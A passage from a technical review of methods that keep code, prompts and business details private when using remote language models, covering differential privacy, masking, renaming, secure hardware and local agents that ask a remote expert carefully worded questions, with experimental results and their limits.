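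*PrivCode* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses DP-SGD only on a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, because the noise does more damage to large models. An extra training term helps the small model follow the programming language's syntax. This model then writes new programs for a list of task descriptions. Software discards the programs that don't run or don't match their description, and a larger model trains on the rest without noise. The guarantee still holds because the larger model never receives the private code.

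To test for leaks, the researchers planted five invented secrets in the training data: an email address, a name, an IP address, a password and a username. When each secret appeared 100 times, models trained without noise reproduced 75% of them on average, while models trained with PrivCode at ε = 4 reproduced none. The guarantee can't explain this result, because 100 copies of a secret raise its privacy budget to 400, which is too high to rule out leaks. The test is therefore better evidence of protection here than the proof, though it covered only five secrets.

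PrivCode treats the task descriptions as public, but a real description might mention a client or an unreleased product. *PrivCode++* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) protects the descriptions as well. A trained component converts random numbers into eight artificial tokens, and a small model learns to write code from these tokens instead of a description. A public model then writes a description for each finished program. When the researchers planted secrets 100 times in both descriptions and code, PrivCode leaked 20% to 40% of them, depending on the model, and PrivCode++ leaked none. PrivCode's leaks did not violate its guarantee, which does not cover the descriptions.

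The two papers test the same four larger models. These are the average pass@1 scores on tasks given as instructions:

| Fine-tuning method | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.8 | 71.3 | 33.7 |
| PrivCode, ε = 4 | 54.3 | 71.0 | 26.1 |
| PrivCode++, ε = 4 | 52.0 | 64.6 | 22.0 |

Protecting the code barely reduces the number of successes on MBPP's easy exercises but reduces it by about a fifth on BigCodeBench. Protecting the descriptions too reduces it further on all three benchmarks.

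A company could also skip the fine-tuning, and then the model couldn't leak any of the company's code. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model scores 61.6 on HumanEval's code-completion tasks and 45.8 on BigCodeBench's. After fine-tuning with PrivCode, the same model scored 43.9 and 27.9 on such tasks, and with PrivCode++ it scored 64.0 and 43.3. On these tests, private fine-tuning either lowered the scores or made little difference. It did better in some other languages, with PrivCode raising the model's Java score from 44.5 to 57.3, though its Rust score fell slightly.

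These benchmarks may understate the value of private fine-tuning because they don't test knowledge of a company's internal libraries, the main reason to train on private code. The 45 problems from Catal and colleagues are the closest to such a test, but they are few and come from public repositories.

### Where the guarantees stop

A guarantee on training data limits what the finished model reveals about that data, but it does not protect prompts. If a developer pastes Tanuma's contract into a model trained with ε = 0.1, whoever runs the model receives the whole contract. The guarantee also doesn't hide the training data from whoever does the training, so a company has to train the model on machines it trusts.

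NOIR protects prompts, but the client needs a copy of the model's vocabulary and of its first and last blocks. Companies with closed models have little reason to hand these over. Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid needing them by joining the first and last blocks of one model to the middle of another, which they treated as closed. The combined model solved 12.4% of the MBPP exercises, a result they describe as far from usable.

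An organisation that is content with an open-weight model can also run the whole model itself and send nothing to a provider. The argument for NOIR is that the client's part costs about a tenth as much to run, according to its developers. In their speed test, however, the client's machine had the same graphics processor as the one machine that ran the whole 32-billion-parameter model. NOIR makes more sense for models too big for the client's hardware.

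Secure hardware could protect prompts sent to a closed model. The prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a sealed area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read. This requires trust in the chip's maker, but it is fast. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests. Encrypted computation doesn't require trust in the chip, but it is far slower. In *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), three servers each hold a scrambled share of the prompt that is unreadable by itself. Producing one token with a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes, so a 200-token function would take about 17 hours. Later systems are probably faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster than PUMA to suit a coding agent.

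These studies measured correctness only on short programs, so the scores may not carry over to whole repositories. An agent works through many steps, and small losses at each step can add up. If ten steps each succeed 92.7% of the time, all ten succeed 47% of the time. At 85.4% per step, that falls to 21%. These estimates are probably too low for a real agent, which can run tests and correct some of its mistakes.

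The protection may weaken too. An agent sends its context again with every request, so a client's name could pass through NOIR's fixed vocabulary thousands of times, giving the provider far more text to search for patterns than a single exercise does. In training, a negotiated fee may appear in the billing code, its tests and a configuration file. Because the guarantee applies to one snippet, it then no longer covers the fee at the advertised ε.

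## Experiments that replace names and values with symbols

Masking, which replaces names and values with symbols, has no mathematical guarantee, so only experiments can show how well it protects them. Researchers have masked database queries and program code and measured how often a model still completes the task. Fewer have measured how much of the hidden material a model can guess.

### A hospital question in symbols

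*MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know how many HIV-positive patients the New York Hospital has admitted. The doctor asks a remote model to turn the question into SQL, the language used to query databases. The model also needs the database's schema, which lists its tables (here patients, hospitals and admissions) and their columns. The model's provider never receives a patient's record, but it learns that the database has a column called `hiv_status` and that somebody is asking about positive results.

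MaskSQL sends symbols instead. It works like this:

1. A small local model ranks the tables and columns by their relevance to the question and drops the least relevant.
2. Another local model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, links words in the question to the schema. It has to work out that "admit" refers to the table `Admissions` and that "positive" is a value in the column `hiv_status`.
3. A program replaces every linked word with a symbol, using T for tables, C for columns and V for values. The question becomes "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?", plus a note of which column each value belongs to. The schema gets the same symbols.
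4. GPT-4.1, running on OpenAI's servers, writes a query in symbols and checks it for mistakes. The query ends with the condition `T2.C7 = 'V1' AND T1.C3 = 'V2'`.
5. The local program looks up each symbol and puts the original back.
6. The local system runs the query on the real database, and Qwen2.5 corrects it in the light of the result. In this example the restored query searches for the word "positive", but the column stores a 1.

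Abedini and colleagues call this abstraction, but it is masking, since each symbol swaps back to one exact item.

The method can work because a query depends mostly on how the words relate to the tables. GPT-4.1 can count the rows where C3 equals V2 without being told that C3 is about HIV. The billing bug was harder to fix under masking because the fix required a fact about the yen that the symbols couldn't convey.

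### What masking cost in correct queries

To test MaskSQL, the researchers chose 300 questions that need complicated SQL from BIRD, a benchmark that pairs questions about databases with correct queries. A generated query counts as correct if it returns the right result.

| Method | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, nothing masked | 75.66% |
| MaskSQL, only people's names, occupations and locations masked | 62.66% |
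| MaskSQL, whole schema and all values masked | 55.66% |
| Best method that runs entirely on local models | 50.66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted directly | 34.33% |

Full masking scored 20 points lower than sending everything to GPT-4.1, a difference of 60 of the 300 questions. It scored 5 points higher than the best local method, but that is only 15 questions, so some or all of the gain could be chance. MaskSQL used about a quarter as many tokens as that local method, but over four times as many as a direct request to GPT-4.1.

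Without the local correction at the end, accuracy fell to 35.33%, about the same as the accuracy of Qwen2.5 alone. Many of the errors the correction fixed were probably small, like the word "positive" in place of a 1. With the real names, GPT-4.1 might have inferred that a column called `hiv_status` that holds whole numbers uses 1 for positive, but it couldn't infer that from the name C3. The masked system therefore still needed a model with access to the real question and data, and a better local model might improve it more than a better remote one.

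### How much stayed hidden

On average, MaskSQL masked 61.36% of the sensitive words in a question. The rest reached GPT-4.1 unchanged because the local model had not linked them to anything in the schema. Abedini and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 the masked question and schema and asked it to guess the original words. It failed on 75.47% of the masked words.

Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 46% of the sensitive words were masked and not guessed, another 15% were masked but guessed, and 39% were never masked. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over questions, so a question with many sensitive words counts no more than a question with one. It probably also overstates the protection, because a guess had to match the original word exactly. An attacker who guessed "illness" for "diagnosis" would have been marked wrong despite learning nearly all of the word's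 meaning.

Sensitive words that the masking missed did more damage than the model's correct guesses at masked words. When the researchers used hand-checked labels to mask every sensitive word, GPT-4.1 failed to guess about 86% of them. Some of the improvement over incomplete masking must come from context, since each word left unmasked makes the symbols around it easier to guess.

Masking only some categories raised accuracy by 7 points, but the share of sensitive words that MaskSQL masked fell by 27 points. By the same rough calculation, about a quarter of the sensitive words then stayed hidden. In the doctor's question, this policy might hide the name of the hospital and leave "HIV status" visible.

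The researchers also had Qwen2.5 write the masked question itself, without first linking words to the schema. This improved both measures of protection, and the share of words that stayed hidden rose to about 57%. But accuracy dropped to 47.00%, below that of the best local method, so the hospital would get better queries by sending nothing.

MaskSQL has a fairly narrow use. It lets through two-fifths of the sensitive words, so a hospital that is barred from sharing patient information can't use it, however good its queries are. A company that could share its data but prefers not to would lose 20 points of accuracy by using it. The method suits an organisation that can tolerate some leaks and values privacy enough to accept the lower accuracy, but even then it needs a better way of finding the words to mask.

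### Why summaries suffer more than translations

In the usual experiment on program code, researchers change names, such as calling a variable `v0` instead of `fee`. They can change every name without affecting how the program behaves. Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether renaming matters.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked models to summarise Python classes, which are bundles of related functions and data. GPT-4o identified one class as the game Minesweeper when the code included names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. After the researchers replaced the names, its summary described updates to a grid line by line and did not mention a game. GPT-4o also graded every summary against a reference, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

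Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate short programs from C++, Go, Java or JavaScript into Python, and ran tests on the translations. They disguised the programs in five ways. Two only changed names, and the other three inserted code that never runs, removed comments and spacing, or applied a learned disguise called CodeCipher. The scores for disguised code are averages over all five methods.

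| Task | Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a class (grade out of 100) | GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Translate a program (% correct) | GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 |

Most of the difference probably comes from the task. A summary has to explain what a program is for, and in ordinary software much of that information is in the names. Renaming leaves intact all the operations that a translation has to reproduce. A model could translate the masked `invoice_total` into Java, including the bug, without knowing that CURRENCY_1 is the yen.

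The two studies used different models and scores, so they can be compared only loosely. Results within the first study can be compared more closely. Le and colleagues had the same models summarise programs from coding competitions, and GPT-4o's grade fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 without the original names. Most names in competition programs are already just one or two letters long, and the purpose of a familiar algorithm is recognisable from the code itself. A function that turned a string into a palindrome got the same summary with or without its names.

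But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 12 points on the same translations where GPT-4.1 lost only 3. Stronger models seem to depend less on names, though even GPT-4.1 sometimes failed without them. It mistranslated a binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list, after the variables `low`, `high` and `mid` were renamed `a`, `b` and `c`. The error was in the loop's stopping condition, and restoring the meaningful names fixed it.

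The translation scores may also understate how much masking reduces performance. The programs were small public exercises, which the models may have seen in training. The instructions also gave the required function name, which can describe the whole task. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, scored 13 points higher on disguised code than on the original. This is hard to explain by the difficulty of the code, which suggests that something else, perhaps how a model formats its answers, also affects the scores.

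### When a name triggers a memory

Names can help a model in ways unrelated to understanding. Le and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output, which depends only on its operations. When they replaced the names with neutral labels such as `var1`, GPT-4o's score on competition programs fell from 82.9% to 75.5%.

To find out why, the researchers changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed too. With the original names, GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 of the competition programs. It did so for 5 when the names were made of easily confused characters, and for 2 when the names were misleading. Familiar names apparently prompted the model to recall an answer it had seen before instead of working it out.

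A model can't recall a company's unpublished code from training, so experiments on public code may overstate how much masking would hurt a model's performance on that company's code. The best evidence for this comes from coding agents.

### Coding agents in a renamed repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a translator that sits between the agent and the repository. It is close to what an organisation would need to mask a whole project. The agent reads `LedgerSuite` wherever the real code contains `QuerySet`, and `Ledger` also replaces `Query` within other names. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay as they are. The translator restores the real names in the agent's commands before they run, and the finished fix uses the original names.

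The researchers combined this renaming with three other changes. They reworded the description of the problem, reordered the functions within each file, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Then they tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. The share of problems solved on a single attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Applied alone, renaming lowered the share more than any of the other three changes did.

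Much of this loss probably occurred because the models could no longer rely on their memory of the problems. Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each model parts of a problem's description but no access to the code. Every model supplied specific details it hadn't been given, such as the files involved, for more than 65% of the problems. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests. The researchers then repeated the main experiment on problems that had appeared after the models' release. The success rate held up, though the agents needed more steps.

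On the older problems, the agent spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the repository. That makes sense, since an agent normally finds files and functions by guessing their likely names. For a company's private code, renaming may therefore mostly make the agent take longer and use more tokens, while only slightly reducing how often its code works.

This is encouraging for masking, but the replacements were ordinary words and related names stayed related, which makes a name like `LedgerSuite` easier to work with than `CLASS_17`. The reworded descriptions also kept everything needed to solve the problem, whereas an organisation with a secret client or fee would want to mask the description too. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether agents reason or remember, and their success rates don't measure how well renaming protects confidential information.

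An older experiment gave a worse result for ordinary-word replacements. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Unseen Horizons*, 2024) had four models write functions for five real C projects, including the database Redis. Each model received a description of the function and the surrounding declarations. The researchers reworded the descriptions and changed names to near-synonyms, such as `addReplyNull` to `appendResponseNull`. With five attempts allowed, the share of functions that passed the projects' own tests fell from 21.1% to 15.8%. It hardly changed on Redis but fell by about half on two of the smaller projects. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and wrote each function without exploring the project or running its tests, whereas an agent can make up for an unfamiliar name by opening the file that defines it.

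The kind of replacement also matters. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) had small models predict the output of 20 short functions. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 63.8% of the time with the original names and 64.2% with meaningless ones, but only 51.8% with names that suggested the wrong purpose. An organisation that disguises its client table as a list of bookings to mislead readers would therefore risk misleading its own agent. A meaningless name such as T1 is less likely to cause errors in the agent's work.

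### CodeCipher's learned disguise

In *CodeCipher*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to automatically learn a way to disguise code that confuses people but not models. Their method produces a fixed table that replaces some tokens with others, such as `def`, which begins a function in Python, with `ret`. It repeatedly adjusts a token's embedding in the direction that reduces the model's errors on a task, moves to the real token with the nearest embedding, and keeps the replacement that worked best. This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers used the open-weight CodeLlama-7B. They then tested the disguised code on other models, including GPT-3.5.

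When CodeLlama was asked to complete half-written programs, its pass@1 fell from 50.60% to 47.56% with CodeCipher and to 42.68% with simple renaming. The code CodeCipher produced no longer ran, which the researchers counted as an advantage because a thief couldn't use it directly.

The evidence of protection was much weaker. The disguise changed only about a tenth of the text, so a provider could still read most of the code. The researchers used CodeLlama-7B itself as the attacker and asked it to restore the original code. Its output contained 34% of the original tokens, against 38% for renamed code. But that output differed from the original in 43% of the text, compared with 10% for the disguised code it started from, so the attacker was too weak to test the disguise.

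CodeCipher's advantage over renaming also disappeared in a later test. Wen and colleagues tested seven models and found that, on average, 54.1% of translations from plain Java worked, compared with 58.2% from renamed Java and 53.7% from Java disguised with CodeCipher. The differences are small and give no reason to prefer a learned disguise to simple renaming if the aim is to keep the code useful.

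### Can a model do the work without seeing through the disguise?

CodeCipher looks for replacements that disguise code but still let the model interpret it. The provider can use the same model, so if a client can get a good summary of the disguised code, the provider can too. Replacements that keep the code more useful to the client might therefore also reveal more to a curious provider.

How serious this is depends on what the organisation wants to hide. Renaming does little to hide the code's logic. When GPT-4.1 turns 90% of disguised programs into working Python, the provider has working copies of those programs. A company's fraud-detection rules would be just as valuable to a competitor if their variables were called `v0` and `v1`.

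Renaming is better at hiding the purpose of the code. GPT-4o's failure to recognise Minesweeper is a problem for a client who wants a summary, but it also protects the client from a provider who wants to know what they are building. The drop in GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 reflects both effects. However, DeepSeek V3 fell only to 76.7 on the same classes, so a provider could choose a model that is better at understanding renamed code.

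The most direct evidence on recovering the names themselves comes from Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026). *More Context, Mixed Results* disguised 51 Java projects with three tools that software vendors use for this purpose, then asked three language models to recover the original names. Under the best conditions, the models recovered 16.42% of the names exactly. They did best on fields, the variables that belong to a class, recovering up to 32.93% exactly when they could draw on other parts of the repository.

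Many of the misses were close. In one method, which the tool had renamed `g`, a Qwen model correctly restored the name `isReadable` but wrote `getResource` instead of `getURL`. A near miss often reveals a function's purpose as well as the original name would, but it helps an attacker little with a client's name, because knowing that CLIENT_1 is a hotel chain doesn't identify Tanuma.

Renaming tools can't easily hide the names of functions from outside libraries, because changing them would break the program. Those names helped the models guess the original ones. For example, the method renamed `g` still called `canRead`, which makes `isReadable` a fairly easy guess for its original name. More context didn't always help the attacker, though, and the models did worse on longer methods.

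A model can succeed at some tasks without inferring what the symbols stand for. GPT-4.1, for example, can translate a loop over `v3` whatever `v3` represents. But if the task depends on a hidden fact, as the general fix for the billing bug depends on the yen, a model that succeeds has either inferred the fact or guessed correctly. Secrecy therefore conflicts with usefulness most in debugging and in questions about what the business needs, and least in mechanical work on complete code.

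Abedini and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the queries and to attack the masking, so they could have tested whether the model succeeds more often on tasks where it can guess the masks, but they report only the averages for each. Wen and colleagues provide more indirect evidence. They asked each model to restore the disguised code before translating it. Among programs that GPT-4.1 had failed to translate in disguise, 76.2% worked after it had restored them, compared with 6.7% for CodeLlama-70B, the weakest model. The models that coped best with disguised code were also among the best at repairing it. But a repaired program can work without containing the original names, and strong models do better on most tasks anyway.

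Restoration also often went wrong. Six of the seven models scored lower overall when they restored the code first. In one Java program that summed a list of numbers, the model's restored version stopped one item too early. A provider who tried to reconstruct a client's code this way would get some wrong names and a few new bugs.

These attack results will become outdated sooner than the rest. GPT-4.1 and the models in Queyrut and colleagues' study are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and a provider that keeps a masked prompt can try to recover the hidden words later with a better model. The 75.47% of masked words that GPT-4.1 couldn't guess is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share that would stay hidden today.

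False names may give better protection than blank symbols. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the attackers in the other studies, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed disguised code. An attacker who sees a blank symbol knows that something is missing, but has no reason to look past a believable false name. However, the client's own agent reads the same false name and may write code for the wrong application, such as a booking system that doesn't exist.

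## Experiments in which a local agent asks a remote model for help

An organisation can also keep its code on its own machines and send out only questions. A small local model reads and edits the files and runs the tests. When it gets stuck, it sends a question to a stronger model that runs on a provider's servers and has no access to the repository. In the billing example, a person had to describe the bug without giving names or amounts. Here the local model has to write the description, and it may reveal too much or leave out a detail that the answer depends on.

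### PAPILLON, an early version for chat

In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tried this arrangement on ordinary chat requests. The local model rewrites the user's request without the personal details and sends the new version to the remote model. The local model then writes the final answer using the reply and the original request. For example, it turned a request for a job application to Wipro in Noida into a request for a formal email to "a company".

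The researchers tested the design on 237 real requests, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. They counted an answer as good if a judging model rated it at least as good as the one the user had received from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

| Who answers, and from what | Good answers | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
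| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 alone, full request | 81.5% | None |
| GPT-4o-mini, details deleted | 77.2% | 0% |

Deleting the details and then asking the remote model gave worse answers than using the local model alone. PAPILLON did better than the local model, but only by four points, or about ten requests. Human raters agreed with the judging model 65% to 71% of the time, so this gain is weak evidence of a benefit. Some of PAPILLON's rewrites also lost the point of the request. For example, one user wanted an email rewritten, but PAPILLON asked the remote model about cheap transport.

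The low leakage didn't carry over to agents. In *PAAC*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) adapted PAPILLON to agents that use tools, with a local model about half the size. The adapted system sent more than 85% of the private details to the provider on three benchmarks. To change a booking, an agent has to pass the exact booking code to a tool, so the local model can't simply paraphrase the request, and small models are bad at deciding what to keep.

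### Training an agent to ask in general terms

A coding agent has the same difficulty, because a vague question about a bug may get a useless answer. Nobody can reliably tell from the wording whether a question is too vague. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, therefore tested each question by carrying on with the repair. Their method, utility-verified abstraction, trains a local agent based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It has five steps:

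1. The untrained agent repairs artificial bugs in public projects. The researchers make it ask the remote expert a question at step 10 and every 12 steps after that, up to five times. They keep the questions only from runs in which the finished repair passed the tests.
2. A second model, the teacher, rewrites each question. It describes every private item by its role and type, such as "a boolean formatting option", and keeps the symptom, what the agent has ruled out and the decision it needs help with.
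3. Software rejects the rewrite if it contains a credential or more than two names that look private, or if it discloses no fewer private items than the original.
4. The researchers restore the repository and the conversation to the moment of the question. They send the expert the rewrite instead, and the agent continues with the new answer. They keep the rewrite only if the repair passes the tests again.
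5. They fine-tune the agent on 300 of these rewrites, mixed with steps from its own successful repairs.

The trained agent then decides when to ask and writes the questions without the teacher. It can ask up to three per task.

A successful replay shows that the rewrite didn't prevent the repair. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not have needed the expert's answer, since an agent that ignored the expert could also pass.

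The teacher sees the original questions, so an organisation that trained on its own code would have to run the teacher itself. But it might not need to train on its own code, because what the agent learned carried over to the main test, which used different projects from those used for training.

### Counting what a question discloses

Jiang and colleagues use two measures of disclosure. Let r be everything the agent has read on the machine before it asks question q, including files, error messages and the output of commands. I(r) is the set of private entities in r: identifiers (the names of functions, variables and so on), file and module names, and paths, except for those on a list of public names. W(r) is the set of all five-token sequences in the lines of r that look like source code, and w(q) is the set of all such sequences in the question. Then

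private entities disclosed = |{u ∈ I(r) : u appears verbatim in q}|

code copied = |W(r) ∩ w(q)|

An agent that asked whether `invoice_total` uses `FEES` correctly would disclose two private entities. The line that calculates the total in the billing function has 18 tokens, so pasting it into the question would add 14 sequences of copied code.

These measures suit source code better than business secrets. If the agent wrote in plain English that Tanuma Hotels pays a fee of 1.9%, that message would probably score zero on both, because neither the client's name nor the fee is an identifier.

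### Results on real bugs

The main test ran each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified three times. The expert was DeepSeek-V3.2 in every row except the two that had no expert. The masking filter replaced names, paths and secrets with placeholders before a question left the machine.

| Agent | Solved | Runs that asked | Private entities per question | Copied sequences per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
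| Untrained, no expert | 25.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Untrained, free to ask | 24.6% | 4.8% | 4.42 | 8.4 |
| Untrained, told to be discreet | 23.8% | 1.4% | 4.64 | 9.5 |
| Untrained, masking filter | 25.0% | 4.6% | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Trained, free to ask | 37.6% | 7.4% | 1.20 | 5.9 |
| Trained, no expert | 36.2% | 0% | – | – |

After training, each question disclosed about a quarter as many private entities and about 30% less code. The filter removed slightly more private entities but left about the same amount of code. Jiang and colleagues suggest also running the trained agent's questions through the filter, which makes sense because the agent can leave out code that the filter would let through.

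The filter ran with the untrained agent, which solved about as many problems without it. The filter's much lower success rate therefore doesn't mean that masking hurt the repairs.

The untrained agent gained nothing from the expert, partly because it asked bad questions. It failed in 59 of the 72 runs in which it asked for help. In 40 of those, it had edited a file that needed changing but got the change wrong. It had usually seen a failing test or an error trace before asking, but none of the questions in the failed runs included a trace, which an expert would want to see. Seven of its 101 questions were copies of the example in its instructions, about a bug unrelated to the task. Its questions also revealed private names.

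### Privacy by silence

The third row of the table shows what Jiang and colleagues call "privacy by silence". They gave the untrained agent the teacher's instructions for describing private items. With them, the agent asked for help in 7 of 500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72 of 1,500 without them. But its questions disclosed no less than before, and none of the 14 replaced a name with a description of its role.

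One of them concerned SymPy, a public mathematics library. Despite its instructions, the agent mentioned `ProductSet`, `FiniteSet`, `is_subset` and `simplify`. The expert suggested a change to `ProductSet`, the agent made it, and the tests failed. The correct repair was in other files.

With the instructions, the agent discloses an average of 0.13 private entities per task, down from 0.30 and almost the same as the trained agent's 0.12. This total alone could mislead a researcher into thinking the agent had learned to disclose less in each question, because the total also falls when an agent asks fewer questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often an agent asks as well as how much each question discloses.

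The untrained agent lost little by asking less, though, because it got no measurable benefit from the expert. Asking less does harm only when the answers are useful. The drop in questions also didn't appear on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where the agent asked as often with the instructions as without them and disclosed 3.17 private entities per question instead of 4.18.

### How much did the expert contribute?

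The trained agent kept most of its improvement with the expert switched off, solving 36.2% of the problems, 10.9 points more than the untrained agent. Access to the expert added 1.4 points, or 21 of 1,500 runs, which could be chance. A company could therefore forbid this agent from asking questions, disclose nothing to the expert and solve almost as many problems.

The explanation is probably the repair steps in the training mix. They came from the agent's own successful runs, so they taught it to repair code as well as to ask about it. When the researchers left them out, the success rate fell from 40.6% to 32.2%. (These comparisons used Claude Opus 4.8 as the expert, with which the fully trained agent solved 40.6%.)

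Without the replay check, the rate fell further, to 22.4%, below that of the untrained agent working alone. Jiang and colleagues think the agent had learned from unchecked rewrites to leave necessary details out of its questions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a vague question can only spoil a run in which the agent asks one, and the fully trained agent asked in just 7.6% of runs. Unless the agent trained without the check asked far more often, most of the 18-point drop must come from runs with no questions. The unchecked examples may also have damaged the agent's ordinary repair work, since the same fine-tuning affects both its questions and its repairs. The check seems valuable for training, but the drop doesn't measure how much harm vague questions do.

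Stronger experts may help more. On Terminal-Bench, the trained agent solved 22 tasks without an expert and 39 with Claude Opus 4.8. But it asked for help on only 10 tasks, so at least 7 of the 17 extra successes came on tasks where it didn't ask. The agent tried each task only once, so some of the difference is probably luck.

The study also lacks a comparison in which the same trained agent, with the same expert, sends full code in some runs and only abstract questions in others. It therefore shows that an agent can learn to ask more discreetly, but provides little evidence of how much this reduces the agent's performance when it needs help. The test code was also public, as in the renaming experiments, so hiding a company's private names might reduce performance less.

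### When help matters

A strong model can help a weak one repair code if it is given enough context. *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (Gandhi, Naik and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining the two on 300 code-repair problems from SWE-bench Lite. In the best arrangement, the strong model wrote the first version of the repair and the weak model revised it until it had the right format. This raised the weak model's success rate by about 62%, nearly matching the strong model's.

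Specific advice also worked. A plan for the particular problem clearly helped the weak model, whereas a summary of the repository did not. Sending only general questions may therefore help less, because the answers may be general too. Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this directly, since they withheld nothing from the strong model.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much withholding information hurt performance where the remote model's help mattered, though in customer service instead of coding. In their system, PAAC, a remote model (Gemini 3 Flash) plans each step, while a 4-billion-parameter local model summarises the results and picks out what to mask. A program then replaces each private value with a label for its type, such as BALANCE. The strict setting masks names, email addresses, dates and less standard items such as products.

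| Share of tasks completed | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone, nothing masked | 49.3% | 37.7% |
| PAAC, nothing masked | 84.7% | 89.8% |
| PAAC, strict masking | 64.0% | 58.5% |

Masking lowered scores by 21 points on the airline tasks and 31 on the shop tasks, and about 16% of the private details still reached the provider. Even with masking, asking the remote model gave much better results than using the local model alone. These losses are at least as large as MaskSQL's 20-point loss on database queries. Jiang and colleagues' filter may have seemed not to lower performance only because their untrained agent made so little use of the expert.

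### Why chat tolerates more hiding than code

Chat requests often need little personal information. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the least a user has to reveal to get an answer as good as the one to the full prompt. They either kept each personal detail, made it more general ("New York" to "a city in the U.S."), or replaced it with a label such as NAME1. They call the last option redaction, but it is masking, because a program puts the original back into the answer. They started with as much hidden as possible and revealed a little more at a time until a judging model rated the two answers equally good.

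For GPT-5, only 5.7% of the details in open-ended prompts had to stay unchanged. Another 8.6% could become more general, and labels could replace the remaining 85.7%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model tested, 69.7% had to stay unchanged. Stronger models apparently work better with missing details, so people who send prompts to the best remote models may be able to withhold more.

A company couldn't use this search as a filter, however, because the search has to send the full prompt to the model to get an answer for comparison. The 5.7% is what would be possible with perfect knowledge of what the model needs. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose in advance what to hide, the models mostly revealed more than necessary. They often made a detail more general when replacing it with a label would have been enough.

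The figure is probably higher for code. The study covered personal details such as names, places and employers, and it excluded chat prompts with a lot of code. A model can write a good cover letter for NAME1 and a program can fill in the name afterwards, but the sensitive part of a repository may be the rule that needs repair, which a program can't add to the answer later.

The standard of success is also stricter for code, because a repair that misses one condition fails its tests, while a judging model may accept a letter that differs slightly from the original. Even in chat, the method of hiding details matters. In the PAPILLON tests, GPT-4o-mini's answers got 11 points worse when all the details were deleted.

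### What a discreet question still reveals

General descriptions also make hidden details easier to guess than labels do. Zhou and colleagues had two other models guess the hidden details. The models recovered 6% to 15% of the details replaced with general descriptions, depending on the dataset, but only 3% to 8% of those replaced with labels. Utility-verified abstraction uses descriptions because the expert needs to know what each item does, but that information also helps a curious provider guess what the item is.

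Jiang and colleagues did not test what a provider could infer from the questions. One of their examples of a discreet question is about a cache key (an identifier a program uses to find stored data) that collides "across tenants". The question contains no private name, but the provider could infer from it that the product serves several customers from one system and may be mixing up their data.

In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference on 100 tasks. Some were Python coding tasks, but none was described as repository repair. In one example, a health authority has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even without the hospitals' names or any quantities, the request suggests a public-health emergency. When such values were removed, the remote model's first guess at the setting or the problem type was right 93% to 99% of the time.

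In some designs, the local and remote models write an answer together, and the local model sends its probabilities for the next token. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) reports that these probabilities can also expose private text that never left the local machine.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PriCon, disguises the whole task. The local model turns the request into a mathematical problem and then into an unrelated story with the same structure. For example, hospitals that need supplies become computing jobs that need graphics processors. To hide the type of problem too, the local model can restate it as finding the cheapest route through a network. It keeps a private list matching the original details to their replacements so it can translate the answer back.

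With both the setting and the type of problem disguised, the remote model's first guess was never right, though a provider that knew its clients were using such disguises might guess better. PriCon needed about six or seven exchanges per task, compared with one for a direct request, and used three to five times as many tokens. PriCon solved every task, but so did every other method in the comparison, so the test couldn't show a loss of quality.

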